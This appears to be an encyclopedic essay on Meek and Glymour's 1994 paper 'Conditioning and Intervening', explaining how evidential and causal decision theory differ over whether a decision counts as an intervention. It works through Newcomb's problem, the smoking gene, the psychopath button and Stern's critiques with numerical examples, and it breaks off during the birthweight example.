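# Meek and Glymour's "Conditioning and Intervening" (1994) and the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory

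## Evidence, causes and interventions in a causal graph

In "Conditioning and Intervening" (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argue that evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same rule of choice. In their view, the two sides give different advice only because they disagree about whether a decision is an intervention, an outside influence that sets one variable in a causal system.

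Glymour, a philosopher of science, had developed a theory of causal inference with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, which they set out in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek was Glymour's student. Hitchcock recounts in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* that Meek and Glymour's 1994 paper applied the same methods to problems of choice.

### Two theories of rational choice

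Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its options are uncertain. The usual method is to score each option by its expected utility, which is the average of how good the option would be in each possible state of the world, weighted by the state's probability.

The method goes wrong if the agent ignores how states depend on acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. The student overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The weights therefore have to reflect some kind of dependence between acts and states, and the two theories disagree about which kind.

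Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of news. The agent supposes that they have just learned that they will do x, and asks how good the world would then look. In the form that the philosopher Reuben Stern gives in *The Chances of Choices*, the score of x is

U(x) = Σ_y P(y|x) V(x,y)

Here P(y|x) is the agent's probability for state y given that they do x, and V(x,y) is the value of doing x in that state. The theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which makes no use of causation, as Jeffrey later noted in *Decision*. The formula also ranks things nobody chooses. A person can prefer news of sun tomorrow to news of rain while knowing they cannot affect the weather.

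Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), wrote that the noncausal theory, "though simpler, does not always give the right answers". Lewis's own version starts from dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete specification of how the things that the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent usually does not know which one is true, and so averages over the candidates:

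U(x) = Σ_K P(K) V(x,K)

P(K) is an unconditional probability, so the score does not include any evidence that doing x might provide for one K over another. Lewis's reason is that no act can influence which dependency hypothesis is true. If acts did have such an influence, a fuller hypothesis would include it, and that hypothesis would be true whatever the agent did.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene

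In 1969 Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had invented. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one whose contents depend on a prediction that a very reliable predictor has already made. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

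| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing. Suppose that value is measured in dollars and that the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. Jeffrey points out that one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough for that.

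CDT recommends two-boxing because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, the expected payoff under CDT is $1,000,000 × q for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, whatever the value of q.

One-boxers often point out that they are the ones who end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that two-boxers would have been even poorer had they taken only one box. Lewis was a two-boxer but thought one-boxers could consistently reject this reply, as Stern (2016) recounts in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*.

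The best known of the less fanciful cases with the same structure goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. In 1959 he raised the possibility that smoking and lung cancer are correlated because a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking does in fact cause lung cancer, but philosophers suppose for the sake of the problem that Fisher's hypothesis is true. In Stern's version, the agent enjoys smoking but worries about the correlation. An oracle then reveals that the gene explains all of the correlation and that smoking does not cause lung cancer. The agent must decide whether to smoke.

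EDT, applied in the obvious way, recommends abstaining if the correlation is strong enough and cancer bad enough, because smoking is evidence that the agent has the gene. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking does not affect whether the agent has the gene, and the pleasure is worth having either way.

Jeffrey worked through a numerical version in which a smoker starts out 30% confident of having the bad form of the gene. The probability of cancer is 9.3% given that the smoker continues and 2.5% given that the smoker quits, so quitting has the better evidential score. But if the smoker learned which form of the gene they had, continuing would score better, whichever form it was.

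### Causal graphs and the Markov condition

In both problems an act is correlated with something that it does not cause. The framework of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, which Meek and Glymour use, provides an exact way of writing such structures down. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to their effects, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. The smoking-gene problem has this graph:

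smoking ← gene → cancer

The gene is a common cause of smoking and cancer. The graph has no arrow from smoking to cancer because the oracle gives assurance that smoking does not cause cancer.

In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines explains that a causal graph may omit causes that affect only one of its variables (such as asbestos, which causes cancer) and intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. But it must include any common cause of two of its variables. A graph that showed only smoking and cancer, and left out the gene that causes both, would have two correlated variables and no correct way to connect them.

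The causal Markov condition links the arrows to probabilities by requiring that each variable, given its direct causes, be probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect. In the smoking-gene graph, this means that smoking and cancer are independent given the gene. Among people with the gene, smokers get cancer as often as non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Smokers still get more cancer overall because more of them have the gene. The condition also entails a version of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle: if two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause.

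The Markov condition is an assumption about causation, and nobody can prove it from probability theory alone. One of Scheines's arguments for it uses structural equation models, which are common in social science. In these models each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an error term for all the omitted influences on that variable. If the error terms are independent of one another, the Markov condition provably holds. Stern mentions two disputed kinds of counterexample, coincidental correlations and the correlations of quantum mechanics, but neither has much to do with the smoking example or Newcomb's problem.

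For bigger graphs, it helps to think about paths. A path is a chain of variables joined by arrows pointing in either direction, and two variables must be independent if every path between them is blocked. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path if that variable is a common cause of its neighbours or a link in a causal chain. A collider, which is an effect of both its neighbours on the path, blocks the path unless one conditions on it or on one of its effects.

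Stern extends the smoking graph with a collider, by supposing that smoking and hair colour both affect a person's popularity:

smoking → popularity ← hair colour

Smoking and hair colour are independent in the population. But suppose that smoking and red hair each make people popular. Popular people without red hair must owe their popularity to something else, so they are more likely to smoke than popular people with red hair. Conditioning on popularity, a common effect of smoking and red hair, therefore creates a correlation between them.

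Paths also help explain a well-known defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells and Huw Price developed in the 1980s. Suppose that the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke, so the graph contains gene → urge → smoking. An agent who notices the urge has already conditioned on it, which blocks the path from smoking to the gene. Smoking then provides no further evidence about cancer, so EDT recommends smoking too. As Stern says, this defence does not cover every case. A Newcomb predictor might consider both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow through on it. Noticing the inclination then leaves some of the correlation in place.

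### What an intervention is

Conditioning on a variable means updating on the fact that it has a certain value, however that value came about. An intervention sets the variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. The stock example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so a low reading is evidence of a storm. If an experimenter moves the needle by hand to positions chosen by a randomizing device, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and its correlation with storms disappears.

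In the framework, an intervention is itself a variable. To represent an intervention on smoking, one adds a variable I with an arrow into smoking and no other arrows in or out:

I → smoking ← gene → cancer

In this example, the variable I has three possible values. One guarantees that the agent smokes and another that the agent abstains, whatever their genes. The third, "no intervention", lets the gene influence smoking in the ordinary way. Smoking is a collider between I and the gene, so by the Markov condition I is independent of the gene and of cancer, even though smoking is correlated with both. Judea Pearl's notation do(x) is shorthand for conditioning on the value of I that sets the variable to x.

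The requirement that the variable I have only one arrow is strict. Scheines imagines an experiment on whether athletic performance affects confidence, in which the experimenters lower performance with a drug. If the drug also acts on the brain and lowers confidence directly, the experiment reveals little about the question, and giving the drug is not an intervention on performance in the required sense.

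The definition does not mention people, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some human actions count as interventions because of their place in the causal structure, not because they are free or because a human performs them. An ordinary choice to smoke is therefore not necessarily an intervention.

### Calculating the effect

By the Markov condition, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For the original graph this is

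P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking|gene) × P(cancer|gene)

To find the effect of an intervention on smoking, drop the factor for smoking and keep the others:

P(gene, cancer | do(smoking)) = P(gene) × P(cancer|gene)

This is because the intervention replaces whatever normally produces smoking and leaves the rest of the system alone. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove the general result, which they call the Manipulation Theorem. An investigator may lack some of the factors, for instance because nobody has identified the gene. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), Pearl developed methods for checking whether a diagram's assumptions are enough to calculate a causal effect from nonexperimental data. Meek and Glymour also discuss extensions to cases where causal knowledge is incomplete.

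An invented example shows how much the results of the two calculations can differ. Suppose 20% of people have the gene. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who lack it, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking is worth +1 to the agent and cancer −100.

Conditioning compares the cancer risk of people who smoke with that of people who don't. The share of people who have the gene and smoke is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the share who lack it and smoke is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so half of all smokers have the gene. Smokers' risk of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%. Among non-smokers, 0.04 / 0.68, or about 5.9%, have the gene, and the risk is about 7.6%.

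Intervening on smoking removes the factor for smoking, so the probability of the gene stays at 20% whichever way the agent sets smoking. The risk of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% in both cases.

| | Probability of gene | Risk of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on smoking | 50% | 27.5% | −26.5 |
| Condition on abstaining | about 5.9% | about 7.6% | about −7.6 |
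| Intervene to smoke | 20% | 14% | −13 |
| Intervene to abstain | 20% | 14% | −14 |

With conditional probabilities, abstaining scores almost 19 points higher than smoking. Under intervention, smoking scores one point higher, which is the value of the pleasure. Lewis's formula gives the same scores as intervening. Its two dependency hypotheses are that the agent has a 50% chance of cancer whatever they do, which has probability 0.2, and that the agent has a 5% chance whatever they do, which has probability 0.8. Smoking scores 0.2 × (−49) + 0.8 × (−4) = −13, and abstaining scores 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−5) = −14.

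The intervention scores depend on the direction of the arrows, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Scheines shows that a common cause and a causal chain through the same middle variable imply the same independencies. Suppose, implausibly, that smoking altered people's genes, so that the graph was smoking → gene → cancer. Every probability in the example could stay the same, so conditioning would give the same risks as before. But smoking would have no causes in the graph, and dropping its factor would leave P(gene|smoking) × P(cancer|gene). Intervening to smoke would carry a 27.5% risk of cancer, compared with about 7.6% for intervening to abstain, so CDT would recommend abstaining as well.

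## Meek and Glymour's claim that a decision may be an intervention

In the smoking-gene example, conditioning on smoking and intervening to smoke led to opposite recommendations. Meek and Glymour argue that both calculations apply the same rule to different events. In their abstract, they contrast conditioning on an event E, such as smoking, with conditioning on an event I, "which is an action to bring about E". They call much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists "misplaced" because it depends on this distinction.

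### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Agents should choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility.
2. The event to condition on is the agent's decision. If the decision is an intervention, the agent should condition on the intervention and not on the act that results from it.
3. An intervention is probabilistically independent of everything that it does not affect.

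It follows that an agent who applies this rule will choose as CDT recommends if they regard their decision as an intervention, and as EDT recommends if they regard it as an ordinary event in the causal system.

Evidential decision theorists already accept the rule of maximising conditional expected utility. Stern writes it so that the decision appears explicitly:

U(x) = Σ_y P(y|decide(x)) V(decide(x),y)

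The mathematics is unchanged, and the formula does not specify what kind of event decide(x) is. The two camps can share this rule only if the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities. The philosopher Franz Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that they can count as conditional probabilities of a particular kind. The independence of interventions follows from the Markov condition, by the same reasoning about colliders that showed an intervention on smoking to be independent of the gene.

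Meek and Glymour conclude, in a passage that Stern quotes, that the difference between the theories comes from "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when people decide, and "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs, and evidential decision theorists think that none does.

Meek and Glymour join neither camp. Like evidential decision theorists, they hold that choosing well takes only "an ordinary calculation of the maximum expected utility", but they agree with causal decision theorists that the relevant probabilities are sometimes "not the obvious conditional probabilities". Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Meek and Glymour also take no stand on whether agents should represent themselves as intervening. They advise working out the causal character of the situation and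 then calculating accordingly.

### The two calculations in Newcomb's problem

To apply the argument to Newcomb's problem, one needs a causal graph. Stern builds one by elimination. The prediction and the choice are correlated, but the choice comes too late to cause the prediction, and the predictor forecasts the choice without controlling it. So the two must have a common cause, such as the agent's earlier behaviour or state of mind. Adding an intervention on the choice gives this path:

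intervention → choice ← earlier state → prediction

The choice is a collider, so the intervention is independent of the prediction.

Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time. Conditioning on the act gives one-boxing an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 and two-boxing an expected value of 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000. If the agent conditions on an intervention instead, the probability that the opaque box is full stays at its prior value, p, whichever option the agent considers.

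| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Condition on an intervention | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

The second row does not use the predictor's 95% accuracy, because that figure describes people whose choices come about in the usual way, and an agent who intervenes is not one of them. Stern quotes Pearl as saying that interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

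On this account, agents who two-box must regard themselves as intervening, and so must think that the predictor cannot predict their choice. This belief is surprising because, as Stern points out, they know that the predictor reliably predicts people in their position and have no reason to think they are an exception.

Many two-boxers do not seem to hold this belief. A LessWrong post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, suggests testing for it by asking what odds an agent would accept on the million after choosing but before the box is opened. On the usual understanding of CDT, an agent who has just chosen both boxes would bet that the opaque box is empty. An agent who thought they had intervened would still give the million probability p.

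Two-boxers usually agree with one-boxers about what the choice causes and what it indicates, but disagree about whether the indication should count, which is a disagreement about norms. Lewis's view fits this description, since he designed his formula to leave out any evidence that the act provides, which would be unnecessary if acts never provided such evidence. Meek and Glymour's diagnosis therefore fits causal decision theorists who deny the correlation better than those who, like Lewis, set it aside.

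### Pearl's view that every real choice is an intervention

Pearl belongs to the group that the diagnosis fits. According to Stern, he argues from common sense that agents should represent themselves as intervening whenever they have a genuine decision to make. They should then maximise

U(x) = Σ_y P(y|do(x)) V(y)

Pearl, in *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, distinguishes a "compelled act", a reaction that an observer can explain, from a "free act", which is a decision. An act may be evidence about the motives that cause such acts, but Pearl holds that this evidence "should never be used to help one decide" whether to act. His claim is about how agents should model themselves when they choose, not that decisions have no causes. In the same slides he calls free will an illusion, and asks what computational use the illusion has and whether the distortion it brings is harmless.

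In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) supports the view by listing what would go wrong if people conditioned on their acts. Patients would stay away from the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He considers the debate settled in favour of causal models.

Pearl's rule requires every decision to be an intervention, but these examples show only that some are. People who move a barometer's needle know that the air pressure is not moving their hand, so they have good reason to think they are intervening.

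### Cases in which the agent cannot intervene

A choice is an intervention in the technical sense only if the intention the agent forms by deliberating is a cause of the act that lies outside the graph and is independent of the act's other causes. Stern describes versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent cannot reasonably believe that their intention is such a cause.

If a predictor is perfect across all possibilities, no one can intervene on the agent's choice. This condition is stronger than a flawless record, because someone who has been right about 100 people might still have been wrong about another. If an outside cause could change the choice, it could make the agent take both boxes after a prediction of one, and the predictor would be wrong in that possible case. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000. The agent could have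 intervened only on the earlier state that led to both the prediction and the choice.

The predictor does not have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose the predictor is wrong 5% of the time and nothing further explains the errors, as some physicists think is true of the outcome of a quantum measurement. Each choice then has a 95% chance of matching the prediction. If agents could break the link between prediction and choice by making up their minds, some choices would not have that chance. So conditioning on the act gives the right probabilities, and one-boxing has an expected value of $950,000.

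Errors that do have a cause don't help the two-boxer either. In another of Stern's cases, the predictor is right 95% of the time and goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the weather and should be certain that they are not intervening. The predictor is just as accurate in the previous case, and in both cases the agent can't tell from the accuracy alone whether an intervention is possible, but has to know where the errors come from.

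Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, makes the point without an exotic predictor. Suppose that certain factors completely determine what the agent chooses, and that the predictor sometimes errs because the available evidence is an imperfect sign of those factors. All the noise is then on the predictor's side of the graph, and nothing outside those factors causes the choice. Schwarz thinks that the agent still has a real choice. Almost nobody believes that robots have free will that escapes causation, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them. He thinks the word "intervene" hides the problem because, in everyday English, anyone who can choose freely between two options can intervene, but this does not follow from the technical definition.

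Schwarz also describes a case in which random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make the agent take one box, whatever the agent's general disposition. Because the fluctuations are independent of the disposition, they meet the technical definition of an intervention. Conditioning on do(one-box) would then mean conditioning on a muscle fluctuation, which the agent does not control and which does not respond to the agent's beliefs or desires. That would be a strange way to assess the merits of choosing one box. Choosing and intervening can therefore each occur without the other.

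### Is it still a choice?

Defenders of Pearl's view can reply that agents who cannot intervene have no genuine choice to make. As Stern sets out this reply on behalf of two-boxers, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent in Newcomb's problem may well be confident that they are not intervening, but they should disregard that possibility, because no advice applies to it, and choose as if they were.

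Stern answers with an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett that agents have something to decide as long as they do not know what they will do but believe they will do whatever they decide. Someone who faces the perfect predictor meets both conditions. They know that one-boxing is the only choice compatible with getting the million, and by deciding to one-box they can rule out two-boxing. What they will do may already be settled, but Stern thinks this is in a sense true of every choice. Even if there is already a fact about whether a person will stand up in five minutes, that person can still deliberate about whether to stand up.

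Dummett also describes what it would be like to have no choice. Suppose the agent believed that, if the closed box were empty, they would be unable to take only that box, however hard they tried. The question of what to do would then be pointless, since the result would be the same whatever they decided. In the ordinary version of the problem, the agent can carry out whichever decision they make.

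This answer seems right about deliberation. An agent who faces a perfect predictor still has to do something, and it would be odd if a theory of choice offered advice only for a situation the agent knows to be impossible. Defenders of Pearl can keep their definition of "genuine choice", but then their theory does not cover many situations where people want advice. Stern adds that this reply is even less attractive when agents are merely unsure whether they are intervening. Such agents plainly have a reason to deliberate, and the possibility that they are not intervening affects how likely the outcomes are.

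### Uncertainty about whether one is intervening

Agents will often be in that position, for instance when they know that a predictor is right 95% of the time but not why it errs. Stern considers a simple rule for them, which he calls hybridized decision theory. It averages the two calculations, using the agent's credence c that they are intervening:

U(x) = c × (expected utility of intervening to do x) + (1 − c) × (expected utility given x)

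He gives an example in which the credence is easy to set. An agent knows that 10 of 100 participants have temporarily received a free will that escapes causation, and that none of the 10 can tell. The agent should be 10% confident of being one of them.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is 50% confident of intervening gets these scores:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000p + 0.5 × $950,000 = $500,000p + $475,000
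- Two boxes: 0.5 × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) + 0.5 × $51,000 = $500,000p + $26,000

One-boxing scores $449,000 higher, whatever the value of p. In general, two-boxing gains $1,000 if the agent is intervening and loses $899,000 if not. It therefore scores higher only if 1,000c > 899,000(1 − c), so c must be above 899/900, or about 99.9%. Under this rule, Meek and Glymour's approach favors two-boxing only for agents who are almost certain that they are intervening.

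Stern rejects the rule, however, because of a problem that a different example illustrates. Moriah is thinking of dyeing her skin yellowish to dress as a zombie for Halloween. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to be fatigued. Moriah knows that her intention to dye her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels. Within this small system, she is intervening, so she can ignore the correlation.

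Now add two variables. A weird obsession with Halloween tends to give children yellowish skin, and it also tends to get them ostracized at school:

fatigue ← iron deficiency → yellowish skin ← obsession → ostracism

Moriah does not want to be ostracized, and she does not know whether she has the obsession, which might be partly responsible for her intention. So she should no longer be certain that she is intervening, and she can reasonably worry that wanting yellow skin is a sign that she will be ostracized. She still has no reason to worry about fatigue.

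The mixed rule makes her worry about both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of children suffer from fatigue, that 40% of those with yellowish skin do, and that Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. The rule puts her risk of fatigue at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% if she dyes her skin, although she knows that dyeing it is no evidence about her iron levels. The rule has only one category for "not intervening", so it does not distinguish an intention that comes from an obsession with Halloween from one that comes from an iron deficiency. Stern's replacement has agents consider which causes might be acting on the intention itself.

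The example also shows that whether a decision is an intervention depends on which variables are in the graph. Moriah's intention is an intervention on the system of iron, skin and fatigue, but it may not be one on the larger system. It would not be one on a complete causal graph of the universe, where nothing acts from outside. Two people could therefore agree on every causal fact about Moriah and still disagree about whether she is intervening, because they have different systems in mind. This complicates Meek and Glymour's claim that the two camps disagree about causal processes.

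### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case that has made even some long-standing causal decision theorists doubt the verdict reached by treating a decision as an intervention. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if it means dying. The agent also believes that only a psychopath would press the button, perhaps because the same genetic condition causes both psychopathy and button-pressing.

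Suppose, using invented numbers, that surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth +10 to the agent, dying is worth −1,000, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. If the agent initially thinks they have a 0.5% chance of being a psychopath, intervening to press has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, so they should press. Conditioning on pressing gives −1,000, because anyone who presses the button is a psychopath and will die.

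Stern reports that most philosophers think the agent should not press the button, although Arif Ahmed has argued that this intuition is mistaken. Stern sides with the majority. An agent who is sure that only psychopaths press the button is also sure that they cannot make themselves an exception by deciding to press it. Even if 1% of those who press do so out of free will, and the agent might be one of them, Stern thinks the agent should probably still refrain.

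The smoking-gene problem has a similar causal structure, with a common cause behind the act and the harm, yet almost everyone thinks the agent should smoke. Stern's tentative psychological explanation is that people may assume by default that their decisions are interventions. On that assumption, smoking is better whether or not the agent has the gene, so the agent doesn't need to ask how likely the gene is. But pressing the button is better only if the agent is not a psychopath, so the agent has to consider how likely that is, and may then notice that pressing the button would itself be evidence of being one.

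*Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* gives a different explanation, that people do not fully believe the correlation in the smoking problem. The figures may come from smokers who never thought about decision theory, and people may sense that the correlation would not hold for someone who had reasoned their way to smoking. This doubt is harder to sustain about the button, since the agent believes from the outset that only a psychopath would press it.

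## Whether an intervention is evidence for what it does not cause

If an agent is certain that their decision is an intervention, Meek and Glymour's argument depends on its third premise, that an intervention is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect. Stern argues that this premise can fail when the agent is unsure what the chances are or already knows something about the results of the choice.

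### Uncertainty about the chances

The premise comes from the causal Markov condition, which is a claim about chance, the objective probability that a causal model assigns to an event. But agents choose based on credence, their own degree of belief. Stern uses an example about two meteorologists to show that a reasonable person's credences can violate the condition.

Someone in New Orleans is certain that rain there on July 31 has no causal connection with bad air in Shanghai on the same day. Two meteorologists have published forecasts, and the person knows that one of them is right about the chances but has no idea which. Both meteorologists treat the two events as independent. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. On July 31 it rains in New Orleans.

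Before seeing the rain, the person's credence in bad air should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Rain was more likely if the pessimist was right, so seeing it raises the person's credence in the pessimist from 1/2 to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3. This raises the credence in bad air to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. Rain in New Orleans is evidence of bad air in Shanghai because it is evidence about which meteorologist to trust.

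One might reply that weather in the two cities must have some distant common cause. Stern answers by replacing the air in Shanghai with a European team winning the next World Cup, which leaves the reasoning unchanged.

A short formula shows when this happens. If x and y are independent under every causal hypothesis that the agent takes seriously, then

P(x and y) − P(x)P(y) = Cov(Ch(x), Ch(y))

P is the agent's credence, Ch is chance, and the covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together across hypotheses. For the meteorologists, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04. The independence carries over to the agent's credences only if the covariance is zero.

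The event x can also be an intervention. In an example from Schwarz, an agent is certain of a graph in which an intervention I has no effect on an outcome O, but is split evenly between two hypotheses about their chances. On the first hypothesis, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and on the second, each has a chance of 0.1. Conditioning on I raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, which raises their credence in O from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

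To apply this to smoking, let I be an intervention to abstain and let O be staying free of cancer. The risk of cancer is 18% given an intervention to abstain and, by the same calculation, 82% given an intervention to smoke. If smoking is worth +1 and cancer −100, abstaining has an expected utility of −18 and smoking −81. The agent is certain that they are intervening and that smoking does not cause cancer, yet they should abstain according to the rule that Meek and Glymour recommend. Schwarz concludes that conditioning on interventions does not yield "a recognizably causal decision theory".

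According to Stern, Meek and Glymour mention a version of this problem but arguably do not appreciate how much damage it does. It does damage only if the agent is unsure how likely they are to intervene and thinks this likelihood is connected with how likely the outcome is.

### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Stern's first repair, in his dissertation, is a rule that he calls interventionist decision theory:

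U(x) = Σ_K P(K) V(do(x),K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, consisting of a causal graph and its associated chances. V(do(x),K) is the value of intervening to do x if K is true. The weights P(K) are not conditional on the act, so any evidence that intervening provides for one hypothesis over another does not affect the result. In the smoking version of Schwarz's example, smoking now scores 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × (−89) = −49 and abstaining scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−90) = −50, so the agent should smoke.

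The rule has the same form as Lewis's but uses causal hypotheses instead of dependency hypotheses. Stern thinks this makes it easier to use, because a causal hypothesis can be limited to a few relevant variables and their common causes, while nobody can think through a complete dependency hypothesis.

This rule assumes that the agent is intervening. Stern's generalised version drops that assumption by replacing do(x) with i_x, the intention to do x:

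U(x) = Σ_K P(K) V(i_x,K)

The intention may or may not have causes inside the graph. Moriah, who was thinking of dyeing her skin for Halloween, can divide her credence between hypotheses on which an obsession with Halloween influences her intention and hypotheses on which it does not. She gives no credence to hypotheses on which iron deficiency influences her intention. Under the rule, she can therefore worry about ostracism without having to worry about fatigue.

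Both rules handle uncertainty about the chances, but adopting either means giving up the idea that evidential and causal decision theorists can share one rule. An agent who follows either rule no longer maximises conditional expected utility, because the hypotheses are weighted without regard to what the choice indicates about them. Huber notes another drawback of the first rule, that its recommendations can depend on how the agent divides up the possible states of the world. Jeffrey's formula does not have this problem.

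Schwarz argues that agents who average over causal hypotheses no longer need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can consider two hypotheses that share a graph but differ in their chances. On one, the opaque box is certain to be empty, and on the other, it is certain to hold the million. Within each hypothesis, an ordinary act of one-boxing is no evidence about the box, because its contents are already certain. Two-boxing therefore scores $1,000 more on each hypothesis, and so also on average. Doing without interventions also avoids Schwarz's earlier objections that an agent may be unable to intervene and that a muscle fluctuation can count as an intervention. The resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

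A conversation with Stern led Schwarz to qualify this argument in *IDT again*. The graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the prediction to the contents of the box. If the box is certain to be empty whatever the prediction was, its contents do not depend on the prediction, and the arrow could be deleted without violating the causal Markov condition. Causal modellers usually assume a Minimality Condition, which forbids any such arrow.

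If the contents still depend on the prediction, even though they have a probability of 1, then one-boxing makes a prediction of one-boxing more likely, which makes the million more likely. This restores the correlation that the argument was meant to remove. Schwarz thinks unorthodox conditional probabilities could block this, but that would amount to building the causal relations into the probabilities by hand.

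With orthodox causal models, an agent who knows the predictor's success rate should probably consider only one causal hypothesis in Newcomb's problem. Averaging over one hypothesis changes nothing, so Stern's rule recommends two-boxing only if the agent's decision is an intervention. Schwarz doubts that it is, since the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever they decide. Averaging therefore removes correlations that come from uncertainty about the chances, but not correlations within a single hypothesis.

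### Indeterminate credences

In *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences*, Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu (2019) propose a different repair, which keeps the Markov condition for beliefs but says that an agent's credences can be indeterminate. A set of probability functions then represents the credences, instead of a single function. The person in New Orleans would hold a set with two members, the pessimist's function and the optimist's. Rain and bad air are independent in both. They become correlated only when one averages the two functions, and the proposal does not require the set to include any averages.

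Stern accepts that this can be reasonable for someone with no view about which meteorologist is right. But the person in his example thinks each is equally likely to be right. If someone is 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads, it seems plainly permissible for them to be 75% confident that it will land heads. According to Stern, nearly all defenders of indeterminate credences accept this kind of averaging in such cases.

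In a note, Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu write that they have yet to make up their "(group) mind" about agents who have probabilities over the members of the set. They think it would be unreasonable to ignore those probabilities, and suggest representing the agent's beliefs by the set and the probabilities together. Their results do not cover this case, which is the one where the problem arises.

*Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* argues more generally that when probabilities are indeterminate, none of the several ways to define independence provides a compelling basis for interpreting a Bayesian network causally.

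### Foreknowledge

The premise can also fail when the agent is certain of the graph and every chance in it. This happens when the agent has foreknowledge, which means already having evidence, at the time of choosing, about something the choice affects. Decision theorists call such decisions "exotic".

In Stern's birthweight problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. She knows that underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked. This is because smoking is one cause of low birthweight and a more dangerous genetic condition is another. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she take it up? The graph is

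intervention → smoking → birthweight ← genetic condition

Birthweight is a collider, and because of the oracle she is conditioning on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of babies have the condition and all of them are underweight. Of the others, 20% are underweight if the mother smokes and 5% if she does not.

| | Probability of the condition, without the oracle | Probability of the condition, given low birthweight |
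|---|---|---|
| Intervene to smoke | 5% | 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21% |
| Intervene to abstain | 5% | 0.05 / 0.0975, or about 51% |

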